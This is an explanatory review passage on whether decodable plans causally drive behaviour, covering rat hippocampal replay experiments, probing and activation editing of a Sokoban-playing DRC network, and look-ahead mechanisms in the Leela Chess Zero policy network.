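To test whether longer ripples help, Fernández-Ruiz and colleagues (2019) used light to activate hippocampal neurons as soon as they detected a ripple. This roughly doubled the ripple's duration, and Scientific American reports that it significantly improved rats' performance in an M-shaped maze. The rats had to recall which way they had gone on the previous trial and go the other way (NYU Langone, *Researchers identify hidden brain signals behind working memory*), as on the outbound trips of the W-track. In a control condition, light after a random delay produced a separate ripple instead of extending a natural one.

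The improvement suggests that the later part of a ripple is useful, which may be why cutting ripples short does harm. But the researchers extended ripples regardless of their content, and the rats were learning the rule over several days, so the longer ripples could have helped them learn faster without informing any particular choice.

Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2024), in *Neurofeedback training can modulate task-relevant memory replay rate in rats*, came closer to testing the current choice. They used their eight-arm maze again, with a different rule at each of the two central ports where rats wait before choosing an arm. At the neurofeedback port, a rat had to wait until it produced a large ripple, which immediately earned it a tone and food. At the other port, it waited for about as long but did not need to produce a ripple. The researchers raised the required ripple size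 over several weeks.

The four trained rats learned to make ripples more often, but not to make them larger. Before the food arrived, the ripple rate at the neurofeedback port was about twice as high as at the other port, and replay of distant parts of the maze was also more frequent. Yet the rats chose no better afterwards. They returned to a known goal equally often from both ports, and when searching for a new goal, they were equally good at avoiding arms they had already tried. Because trials at the two ports were mixed at random, this is a direct test of whether extra replay affects the next choice.

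The neurofeedback experiment tests planning less directly, because the researchers rewarded ripples for their size and not for what they represented. The mixture of replayed places hardly changed, and old goals remained over-represented. We would not expect a rat to choose better after replaying more arms that no longer held food. The rats also partly compensated by leaving the neurofeedback port sooner after eating, so they produced fewer ripples in that period. Over the whole wait, the ripple rate was still higher at the neurofeedback port, but the difference was smaller. Gillespie and colleagues expect that longer blocks of neurofeedback would affect memory.

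### Activating or rewarding particular places

A few experiments have controlled which place the hippocampus represents. Robinson and colleagues (2020) recorded place cells in mice moving through a virtual environment, then used light to activate a small number of cells chosen for the locations they represented. Activating cells for the reward location made the mice more likely to lick for a reward, as they normally did there. This is good evidence of causal use, because the stimulation affected behaviour immediately, rather than through learning over days, and the effect depended on which location the cells represented.

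But the mice need not have been planning. If activating place cells for the reward location makes a mouse lick, the simplest explanation is that the mouse behaves as though it has arrived, which would require only a cached policy of licking at that location. To show that place cells can represent a future destination, researchers would have to activate cells for a distant place and see the mouse set off towards it.

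Rats can also learn to represent distant places on purpose. Lai and colleagues (2023) used a decoder to connect rats' hippocampal activity to a virtual environment. A rat could move itself or a virtual object towards a goal by producing activity that represented a remote place, without physically making the journey. Coulter and colleagues (2025) chose a location and rewarded rats for representing it when the rats were elsewhere. The rats came to do this more often, mostly outside ripples.

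Both experiments selected activity by its content, and both show a degree of control that planning would require. A rat that could represent only its current location could not use its place cells to compare destinations. But neither experiment tested whether such representations guide a rat's own choices. In the virtual environment, hippocampal activity produced movement because the experimenters had built equipment to connect the two. In the other experiment, the rats earned a reward for the representation itself, and over days they learned how to control their hippocampal activity, not which arm to enter next.

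### Interrupting one path just before a choice

None of these experiments interrupts replay of one particular path in an awake animal that is about to choose. A PubMed search for papers from 2024 onwards found no such experiment, though a single search could have missed one.

The necessary parts exist separately. Gridchyn and colleagues selected replay by content in sleeping rats, and Deceuninck and Kloosterman switched disruption on and off between trials in awake ones. A combined experiment would decode replay as a rat paused before a choice. Whenever the replay represented the left arm, the equipment would decide at random whether to interrupt it or to send the same pulse after it had finished. The effect of the replay would then be

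P(choose left | left replay completed) − P(choose left | left replay interrupted)

The rat would have the same history and, on average, the same intention in both cases, so neither history nor intention could explain a difference. If rats tend to follow the path they replay, the result should be positive. If they use replay to evaluate the path, the result should be positive or negative depending on whether the left arm is the better option. The researchers would also have to interrupt replay of the right arm, to check that the pulses did not bias the rat towards one side.

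Such an experiment would be hard to do because the equipment would need to identify the replayed path before most of it had played out, and detecting a ripple already takes a third or more of the event. On a W-shaped track, a replay that starts at the far end of the centre arm looks the same for both choices until it reaches the fork. There may also be little to interrupt, since the rats in the eight-arm maze replayed the arm they were about to enter less than once per trial.

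## Does a Sokoban-playing network act on the plan that can be decoded from it?

Researchers can alter one represented path much more easily in an artificial network than in a rat that is about to choose, and they can have the network play the same game with and without the change. They have done this most thoroughly with networks that play Sokoban.

In Sokoban, the player moves one square at a time around a walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. A program generates a very large number of levels, and researchers test networks on levels the networks have not seen, so memorising solutions is not enough.

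### A network that does better when it waits

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the network used in most of this research. Its hidden state has the same layout as the board, with a separate set of numbers for each square. Each layer updates a square's numbers mainly from those of the square itself and its immediate neighbours, using the same weights across the board. The standard version has three layers and runs through all of them three times before every move. Each run is called a *tick*. The hidden state carries over to the next move, so a computation can continue for many ticks.

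The DRC learns from rewards alone and has no built-in planner. Guez and colleagues looked for signs of planning in its behaviour, not in its internal workings. They tested whether it could cope with new situations, learn from few examples and make use of extra time, as a planner should. It solved 99 per cent of new levels at the easiest difficulty. Although it had trained only on levels with four boxes, its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven.

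To test the effect of extra time, they made the trained DRC stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. Its performance on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5 per cent, although the board had not changed. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not laid out like the board, did not improve. We would expect the DRC to gain from waiting if it were working out a solution, but also if it were merely slow to recognise positions, so this result doesn't show what the extra computation consists of.

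### A map of future pushes

Bush and colleagues trained two probes to look for a plan in the DRC's hidden state. The first, described in an earlier section, predicts the direction in which a box will next leave each square. The second predicts the direction from which the player will next step onto each square, if it ever does.

On most squares the right answer is "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would be highly accurate. The probes were therefore scored by F1, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases that it finds. For box pushes, the F1 score averaged over the five possible answers is 0.87, 0.93 and 0.87 in the first, second and third layers. For the player's steps, it is between 0.80 and 0.86. The same probes trained on the raw board scored only 0.25 and 0.23.

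This baseline is weak because it uses the contents of only one square, while the hidden state at that square already includes information from elsewhere on the board. The baseline's score rose to 0.52 for box pushes and 0.46 for the player's steps when the probes received a three-by-three patch of squares. The probes on the hidden state gained much less from the larger patch but still scored far higher. The network therefore seems to store what will happen at each square in the part of its memory that corresponds to that square.

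To test whether the plan took another form, such as a list of coming moves, Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the player's move one to ten steps ahead from a layer's entire hidden state. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the square-by-square ones, yet they did only slightly better than probes trained on the board. So the DRC seems to represent its future as a map of routes. If we start at a box and follow the directions from square to square, we get a sequence of pushes, which counts as a plan. But the map does not directly show which box will move first.

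### What happens during the extra time

Bush and colleagues then made the network stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and decoded the map after each tick. Across 1,000 games, the map became steadily better over these ticks at predicting what the network eventually did. This alone is weak evidence that the plan was improving, because later maps are decoded closer to the moment when the network acts, and a map can match behaviour more closely without the behaviour getting any better.

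A set of levels designed to test planning provides stronger evidence. In each, the player starts beside a box that it can immediately push onto a target. But this target lies at the mouth of a corridor, and a box there would cut the player off from another box and target at the far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the network needed no extra time steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10, and three when it was 14. In the decoded maps, the player's planned route grew backwards from the far end of the corridor during the extra steps, and the planned push changed when the route reached the mouth. This may explain why the network needed more time for longer corridors.

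In some other examples, the map first showed a short route for a box, then a longer one, because the player could not have got behind the box to push it along the short route. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route in the middle of a game, the network formed a new route around it. When they removed a wall, opening a shorter route, the plan changed in three of the five examples they present. These are selected cases from handmade levels, and Bush and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as qualitative.

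Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC and found that it also takes extra steps that allow more time for computation. In some levels, the player walks in a circle and returns to its starting square without touching a box, even though each step slightly reduces the reward. The researchers recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels. Most began within the first five steps, before the network had made many pushes that it could not undo.

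The cycles occurred when the plan was poor. On hard levels, the F1 score of the decoded box routes was 51 per cent at the start of a cycle and 68 per cent at comparable moments in other games. The score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 outside them. Making the network wait for six steps at the start of a game removed about three-quarters of the early cycles. The researchers also replaced cycles with the same number of steps standing still. In at least 60 per cent of levels, the player then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more. When they trained new networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, standing still replaced much of the cycling.

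Pacing therefore seems to serve a purpose, and training must have favoured it, but the network may not represent that it is stalling. A probe for whether the player was in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for always answering "yes".

Extra time mainly keeps the network from pushing boxes too early. In levels that it could solve only after waiting, the network without the wait pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. Waiting six steps raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 per cent, but waiting more than 16 steps lowered it slightly.

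### Forcing the network to take a longer route

To find out whether the network acts on the decoded routes, Bush and colleagues changed them. They built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. The network normally took the short route in both. At every step, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the hidden state at each square on the short route. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the player or box had moved past that point. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

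As a control, they added random vectors of about the same size. The table gives the percentage of levels in which each kind of vector succeeded, averaged over five sets of vectors, with standard deviations for the random ones.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe vectors | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's route, random vectors | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 27.8 ± 37.9 |
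| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 ± 13.9 | 30.9 ± 25.8 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The probe vectors did much better than the random ones in every layer, but the random results for the player's route varied widely. The five results averaged 27.8 per cent with a standard deviation of 37.9, so at least one random set must have succeeded in more than two-thirds of the levels. Such a high success rate is plausible because the researchers added most of the vectors along the short route, where almost any disturbance might drive the player away. The box result in the third layer is easier to interpret, since random vectors hardly ever worked.

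A further experiment supports this explanation. When Bush and colleagues edited only the long route and left the short one alone, the interventions succeeded less often, and the success rate fell much more for the player's route than for the box's. So the near-perfect results for the player depended heavily on marking the short route as one the player would never take. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network plans the player's path largely by avoiding certain squares.

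Bush and colleagues also tried to help the network. They made 200 levels like the corridor levels described above, which the network solved only with extra time. At the mouth of the corridor, they added the vector for the player stepping onto that square. This vector represented a later step and did not directly specify where to push the nearby box, but adding it could lead the network to push the box out of the way and solve the level, much as extra time did. The edit worked well in the second layer. Editing the planned direction of the box worked no better than random vectors in that layer, but was much more successful in the third. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between planned steps in the second layer or between the second and third.

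This comes close to the test that still hasn't been done in rats, because the edit inserts a specific future step and changes what the network does now. The result doesn't prove that the network predicted that the box would block the corridor. The added activity might just have made it less likely to push a box onto that square.

Their final evidence comes from copies of the network saved after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. Copies with more decodable plans also benefited more from extra time. The two abilities may be connected, but many things improve early in training, so we would expect even unrelated skills to correlate somewhat.

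### Accurate probes that barely steer

Bush and colleagues' levels were simple and offered a clear choice between two routes. Taufeeque and colleagues tested their DRC on standard hard levels, with about 24,000 test cases for their main measure. They also used a more precise edit. If h is the activity at a square and p is the probe's set of weights for a direction, the probe's score for that direction is h·p. They made the smallest change that raises this score to a chosen level α:

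new h = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

They also set the scores for the other directions to zero. The *causal effect* is the percentage of edits after which the network did what the edited activity represented. To allow for edits that would ruin the level, the best-case figure counts a case as a success if the network followed any of the three alternative directions without pushing a box into an obvious dead end.

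| Probe | F1 score | Average causal effect | Best-case causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of player | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

All four probes can predict something about the network's future, but only the box-direction probe gives much control over it. The next-box probe is slightly more accurate than the player-direction probe but has an even smaller effect. The F1 scores alone would not show these differences in effect. The table suggests that the network acts mainly on the planned directions of the boxes, or at least that the other probes have not found the activity it uses.

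In Bush and colleagues' results, too, layers with more accurate probes did not always have higher intervention success rates. Their box probes were equally accurate in the first and third layers, but interventions succeeded in 56 per cent of levels in the first layer and 81 per cent in the third. The second layer had the most accurate probe, but its success rate fell between the other two.

Vectors for the player's direction worked almost perfectly for Bush and colleagues but poorly for Taufeeque and colleagues on hard levels. One reason is that Bush and colleagues changed every square on the short route and kept doing so throughout the game, while Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the square where the player or box currently was. This left the neighbouring squares representing the old route, and Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the contradiction makes the network malfunction.

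That cannot be the whole explanation, because their box edits also changed a single square and worked about half the time. The type of level matters too. In Sokoban, the player's path largely follows from the box routes, since the player has to stand behind a box to push it. The player's planned direction should therefore matter most when the player is walking without pushing a box, as it was when choosing a path in Bush and colleagues' levels. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same in a simple level of their own, where editing the player's direction determined which of two equally good paths it took to a single box. In levels with more possible routes, editing the box's direction worked better.

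The network often did not follow an edit that would have made it push a box against a wall when the box would later have to come away from it. When the researchers forced the network onto a poor route and then stopped editing, it usually found a better one and switched to it. We would expect both results if the network keeps checking its plan against the board, but the contradictory activity that single-square edits leave behind could also explain why those edits failed.

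A network doesn't need memory to represent a plan of this kind. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, which has many layers but keeps nothing from one move to the next. A probe on all its layers predicted box directions with an F1 score of 84.5 per cent, almost as well as in the DRC. The ResNet must recompute its plan at every move, so waiting does not improve the plan. After the same amount of training, it solved 59 per cent of medium-difficulty levels, while the DRC solved 77 per cent. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet.

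### How the network builds and prunes a route

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues went beyond probes and worked out much of how the DRC computes its plan. Each of its three layers has 32 *channels*, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. They inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 represent future routes. In these *path channels*, strong activity at a square means a box or the player will move from there in a particular direction. Some channels represent the next ten steps or so, and others the more distant future. This lets the network represent two boxes that will pass through the same square at different times and in different directions.

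They tested these labels by erasing what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps. The share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

Editing the channels directly also gave better control than using the probes. Edits to the box channels worked in 86.3 per cent of cases, compared with a best-case score of 82.5 per cent for the probe. Edits to the player channels worked in 53.2 per cent, compared with 20.7 per cent for the probe, and would probably have done better if the researchers had excluded moments when the player was pushing a box. They conclude that the probes had given weight to channels that only accompany the plan as well as to those that drive behaviour.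 This helps to explain how a probe can predict accurately without giving good control over the network's behaviour.

The most effective edits, with a 99.7 per cent success rate, were to a few channels that represent only the next move. Like the motor nerve in an earlier example, these channels show how a decision becomes an action, but the success of editing them is not evidence of a plan.

The network builds a route by means of its *kernels*, small grids of weights that determine how activity at one square affects the squares around it. It does so in several stages:

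- Kernels that respond to boxes and targets start short pieces of route beside them.
- Other kernels extend each piece by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Those that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn, so routes tend to turn only when they can't go straight on.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which stops the extension.
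- The same kernels carry this negative activity back along the route and erase it, which allows an alternative to grow.
- Where two routes for the same box compete, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the erasing step by intervening on it. In one large level, a route grew backwards from a target, took a wrong turn and hit a wall. Normally the network erased that branch and found another. When the researchers changed the negative activity at the wall to positive, the network kept the bad branch and planned a route through the wall. They repeated the edit in 512 levels at moments when part of a plan was fading next to a square with negative activity. The edit stopped the fading in 85 per cent of cases in the long-term channels and 49 per cent in the short-term ones, where negative activity also has other functions.

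Their account also let them improve the network without retraining it. Routes in the DRC fade when they are much longer than those in training, and the network fails on some very large boards. Making the relevant kernels 1.2 times as strong let it solve a level 40 squares wide, although it was trained only on boards 10 squares wide. They found the same basic structure in four other DRCs that they trained from different starting points.

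### Which conditions for planning does it meet?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search. They saw it replace one plan with another but found no sign that it held competing plans at once or assigned a value to each. A probe could predict the network's overall estimate of its future reward almost perfectly, but it might have done so just by counting the squares on the planned route. The amount of waiting a level required also did not correlate with how much work A*, a standard search program, needed to solve it.

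The later paper changes part of this conclusion. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one suppressed the other within a couple of steps. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. The network can therefore represent rival routes at the same time and has a mechanism for choosing between them.

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the strength of activity in the path channels to a value, because targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the network picks the route with the stronger activity. But the activity doesn't estimate reward, because each extra step reduces the reward and the activity doesn't reflect a route's length. The network usually picks the shorter route only because it connects first. In one test, the researchers gave the network two partly built routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two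 squares short of the target, and it chose the longer one.

The DRC seems to meet two of Bush and colleagues' three conditions for planning, at least for the boxes. It forms plans for where to push them, and those plans influence its actions in the way their content predicts. The evidence is strongest in simple levels, but box edits also worked in hard ones, and the reverse-engineering shows how the plan leads to the next move.

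The network meets the remaining condition, that it evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences, in a limited sense. The kernels work as part of a model of the game, since they mark the square that a push would lead to and rule out pushes into walls. The network keeps or drops a route depending on where it leads, which is more than a cached policy does if it only looks up a response.

The hardest consequences to foresee in Sokoban, however, are the effects of one box on another. The corridor levels suggest that the DRC can take some of these into account, but the known mechanism does not fully explain how, or what determines when the network switches from one box to the next. The network also sometimes fails. For example, Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level in which it endlessly tries to push two boxes onto the same target. If the DRC does search, researchers have so far found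 only a competition between routes for a single box, not a comparison of complete solutions.

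## Does a chess network that looks ahead act on what it finds?

The Sokoban networks usually followed the box routes that researchers decoded or edited, at least in simple levels. A chess network is a harder case because it can play a different move from the one its look-ahead favours.

The network comes from Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. The full engine runs a tree search, which tries out sequences of moves and uses the network to assess the resulting positions. To find out whether the network has learned to look ahead by itself, researchers leave out the search and study its *policy network*, which takes in a position and gives a probability for every legal move after one pass through its layers. Unlike the Sokoban network, it can't pause, so any look-ahead has to happen in that single pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues report in *Evidence of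 Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) that a Leela network playing without search reached ratings above 2600 on the website Lichess, far above those of most amateurs.

Leela's policy network is a transformer, like most language models, but it has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares instead of each token of text. Each of its 15 layers contains 24 *attention heads*, which move information between squares. For each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, a head computes an *attention entry*, a number that determines how much information one square takes from the other. At the end, the network scores each move using only the activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela would also represent future moves at the squares those moves involve.

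### How a weaker network chose the puzzles and the altered boards

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each is a position with a single winning move, together with the best continuation for both sides. They count each side's turn as one move, so the solver makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move looks like a blunder to anyone who has not foreseen the rook move.

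To find puzzles that probably require look-ahead, the researchers compared Leela, which has 109 million parameters, with a much weaker network that has 390,000. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50 per cent and the weaker network gave each of them at most 10 per cent. The weaker network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, so that the continuation was fairly predictable. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

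Activation patching also needs a second board to supply the replacement activity. For each puzzle, the researchers generated a few hundred boards that differed from the original by one added pawn, one missing pawn or one displaced piece. They kept the boards where Leela's probability for the original solution fell below 10 per cent but the weaker network's assessment of that solution hardly got worse. From these, they picked the board that changed the weaker network's output least. A change that affects only Leela's output is more likely to involve something that requires look-ahead, whereas a change that affects both networks may have an obvious explanation, such as a new pawn attacking the square where the piece lands.

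### Three signs of look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues first patched one square at a time in each layer and measured the change in the log odds of the correct move. For a move with probability p,

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. A move with a probability of 50 per cent has log odds of 0, so this reduction would bring it to −1.88:

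p = e^(−1.88) / (1 + e^(−1.88)) ≈ 0.153 / 1.153 ≈ 0.13

A reduction of 1.88 in the log odds would lower a move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent. For comparison, the researchers used the square where patching had the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. Patching it lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 37 per cent. Whether a reduction of 1.88 changes Leela's choice depends on the move's initial probability. A move that began at 90 per cent would fall to 58 per cent, and Leela would still play it.

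The most important square also changed across layers, from the altered square in early layers to the third move's landing square in middle layers and the first move's landing square in late layers. This suggests that information about the third move travels to the first move's landing square, and the second experiment examined how. One head in layer 12 often had a large attention entry that moved information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this entry to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect.

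Other heads seem to help compute the consequences of the third move. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose attention follows the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If the third move was a rook move, for example, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information away from its landing square. Interventions like this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles whose solutions continued beyond the third move. Blocking heads for the wrong type of piece had little effect.

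Finally, the researchers trained a probe to read the third move from Leela's activations, given the landing square of the first. It was 92 per cent accurate, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

The patching and zeroing experiments mainly test necessity. When patching replaces information about the third move with activity from a board on which the combination fails, Leela becomes less likely to start the combination. Jenner and colleagues did not insert a different third move and check whether Leela chose a first move to suit it. The box edits in Sokoban came closer to that test.

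### What the choice of puzzles leaves out

Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead in some positions, and their selection of puzzles suits that claim. Results on these puzzles don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games. The researchers kept about 2.5 per cent of the original puzzles and excluded most of the others because the weaker network could solve them.

The selection also favours sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that has just moved there. In the remaining 17 per cent, the effects were generally much weaker, and zeroing the single attention entry did less than zeroing the other 4,095. Part of what the researchers found may therefore be a mechanism for sacrifices.

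It was reasonable to keep only puzzles that Leela solves, because when Leela gets a puzzle wrong, it may not represent the best continuation at all, and researchers would not know which other line to look for. As a result, though, the continuation they looked for always began with the move Leela preferred. The study could not have found a case in which look-ahead supported the right move and Leela played another.

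### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to longer solutions. In many types of puzzle, patching the landing square of the fifth move also made the correct first move less likely. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe could predict that square only slightly better from Leela than from an untrained network, so the seventh move is probably near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

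The results depended strongly on the pattern of the moves. A future move mattered most when the opponent had just captured on the square of the solver's previous move, and least when it landed on the same square as the opponent's reply. This held for the third and fifth moves and, less clearly, for the seventh. That suggests Leela uses similar mechanisms for nearer and more distant moves. The head in layer 12 was especially important when the line ended in checkmate, while another head in that layer mattered more in other positions.

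Probes could also decode the opponent's moves, often with high accuracy, but patching the squares those moves landed on had no clear effect unless one of the solver's own moves landed there too. Leela may use this information in a way that patching one square doesn't reveal, or it may not use it.

Jenner and colleagues examined one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether Leela compares several lines. To study this, Cruz looked for positions in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent each and predicted a clear continuation after both. Only about 600 of 4 million puzzles met all the requirements. Patching the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other.

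This is closer to a test of content, because the direction of the effect depends on which line the patched square belongs to, but it is still weak evidence that Leela compares the lines. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to one, so anything that weakens one candidate strengthens the others. Leela could assess both moves separately without comparing their lines. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, traced the computation behind candidate moves in a newer Leela network and found that the pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel. Cruz also acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. For example, a network might recognise a familiar mating pattern that includes the square h4, and patching h4 would then stop it from recognising the pattern.

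### Solutions that appear and then disappear

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that Leela gets wrong. They adapted a method called the *logit lens*, which shows which move the network would choose if the remaining layers contributed nothing. In many puzzles, the correct move was the top choice in some middle or late layer but not in the final output. They call these *forgotten puzzles*.

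In one of them, Black can win by giving up a rook for a pawn. The table shows the probabilities, at several stages of the pass, of this sacrifice and of the rook check that Leela finally rated higher.

| Stage | Rook sacrifice (%) | Rook check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 71.7 | 0.5 |
| Layer 10 | 88.0 | 2.0 |
| Layer 12 | 86.9 | 3.5 |
| Layer 13 | 61.0 | 16.9 |
| Final output | 12.1 | 40.4 |

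Leela has a second output that estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss. When the researchers gave the network the position after the sacrifice, it put Black's chance of winning at 97.9 per cent. For the position after the rook check, the estimate was 0.8 per cent.

Sandmann and colleagues filtered the Lichess puzzles for difficulty much as Jenner and colleagues did, and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. A puzzle counted as forgotten only if Leela also gave each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the earlier moves had been played. Leela could therefore finish the combination but did not start it. About 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent Leela chose a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check, instead of the solution. About 46 per cent ended in checkmate, half of them on the solver's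 second turn.

A middle layer could favour the correct move by luck, because early and middle layers tend to favour aggressive moves and puzzle solutions are often aggressive. So the researchers repeated the three look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles, measuring the small probability that Leela still gave to the correct move.

All three gave results similar to those for solved puzzles, though the effects of the interventions were somewhat smaller:

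- Patching the landing squares of the third and later moves had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. In 85.9 per cent of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for this test, patching the third move's square did more than 95 per cent of patches to random squares.
- Zeroing the single attention entry in layer 12 lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. In one mate in two, the correct move fell from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent.
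- The probe could read the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. Probes on an untrained network were also less accurate on the forgotten puzzles, so the difference may not be specific to look-ahead.

This is good evidence that look-ahead was active in most of these puzzles. It is less clear how often look-ahead made the correct move the top choice. The researchers tested this in 2,068 puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and in which the correct move was still the top choice at the second-to-last layer. Zeroing the single entry removed the correct move from the top in 29.9 per cent of them, while zeroing all the other entries in that head did so in 9.8 per cent. When they also cut the matching entry in a head in layer 13, the figure rose to 44.4 per cent, against 7.5 per cent for a control. Sandmann and colleagues treat these figures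 as minimums because the information can take other routes. In many of the puzzles, however, simpler preferences might have been enough to favour the correct move.

Leela's estimates of its winning chances are another reason for caution about whether look-ahead had found a win in the forgotten puzzles. At the start of these puzzles, the average estimate was 21.6 per cent, compared with 63.0 per cent for solved puzzles. It rose to 75.6 per cent after the correct move was played. The estimate uses the output of the final layer, so the process that suppressed the correct move may also have lowered the estimate. But we would also expect a low estimate if look-ahead had found some support for the move without establishing that it wins.

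### Steering against safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe moves was suppressing the solutions. To measure such preferences, they used hand-written formulas from an older chess engine, Stockfish 8, that score features of a position such as the safety of the king. For a feature c, the preference of a layer is the change in c that its move probabilities would produce on average:

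preference = Σ P(move) × [c(position after move) − c(current position)]

In 10,000 positions from ordinary computer chess games, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected Leela's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. Their preference for moves that created threats declined.

The researchers then steered the network against this tendency. Using the same ordinary games, they found a direction in layer 13 that controls how much Leela favours reducing the opponent's threats. When they pushed the activity the other way by half its typical size, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. They had chosen the direction and strength on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, where Leela solved 519 more puzzles with the same setting but failed 129 that it had solved before. Pushing in random directions had much less effect.

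The recovery might occur because steering makes Leela more aggressive, rather than because it removes an obstacle to look-ahead. Greater aggression would help with puzzles whether or not Leela had worked out the solution. In the separate set, Leela also solved, with steering, 34.4 per cent of the puzzles for which no layer had previously produced the solution.

Sandmann and colleagues tested part of this explanation and found that steering worked moderately better with features that were good at identifying captures, checks or sacrifices. But three of the four features related to safety worked better than this relationship predicted. Steering at layer 2 instead also supported their view, because the middle layers changed little and about three-quarters of the improvement in the recovered puzzles arose in the final layer. So the steering seems to have weakened a late preference more than it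 helped Leela find solutions. A more direct test would be to steer the network and cut the look-ahead entries at the same time. If the recovered solutions depend on look-ahead, many should disappear again.

Lin and colleagues found a similar bias in a single position, using different methods on the newer network. White could give checkmate immediately, but Leela gave the mating move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. They traced the mating move's low probability to features that overweighted defence. Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks, but ran their causal tests on only one network.

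Training did not directly teach Leela to avoid these solutions. The policy network learns to match the results of tree search, and when the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the search gave the correct move an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits. Leela probably never saw such positions in training and applied a preference that works well in ordinary games. The full engine can correct the mistake. It played the right first move in 53.7 per cent of forgotten puzzles after examining up to 8 positions, and in 99.1 per cent after up to 2,048. Conclusions about how the policy network uses its look-ahead therefore don't carry over to the full engine.

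### Two claims that need separate evidence

*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), a study of networks that plan delivery routes, adopts a two-step method from the research on Leela and Sokoban. Researchers first probe the network for a future decision, then intervene to establish that the network relies on it. Both steps succeed on the forgotten puzzles, yet Leela plays a different move.

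"Relies on" can mean that the representation affects the probability of an action, or that it determines which action the network takes. In the mate in two, cutting the attention entry made the correct move less likely, so look-ahead was affecting the output. But Leela's top choice was another move both before and after the cut. If Leela always plays its top choice, look-ahead did not change its move in that position. If it chooses moves at random according to their probabilities, look-ahead would occasionally lead it to the checkmate.

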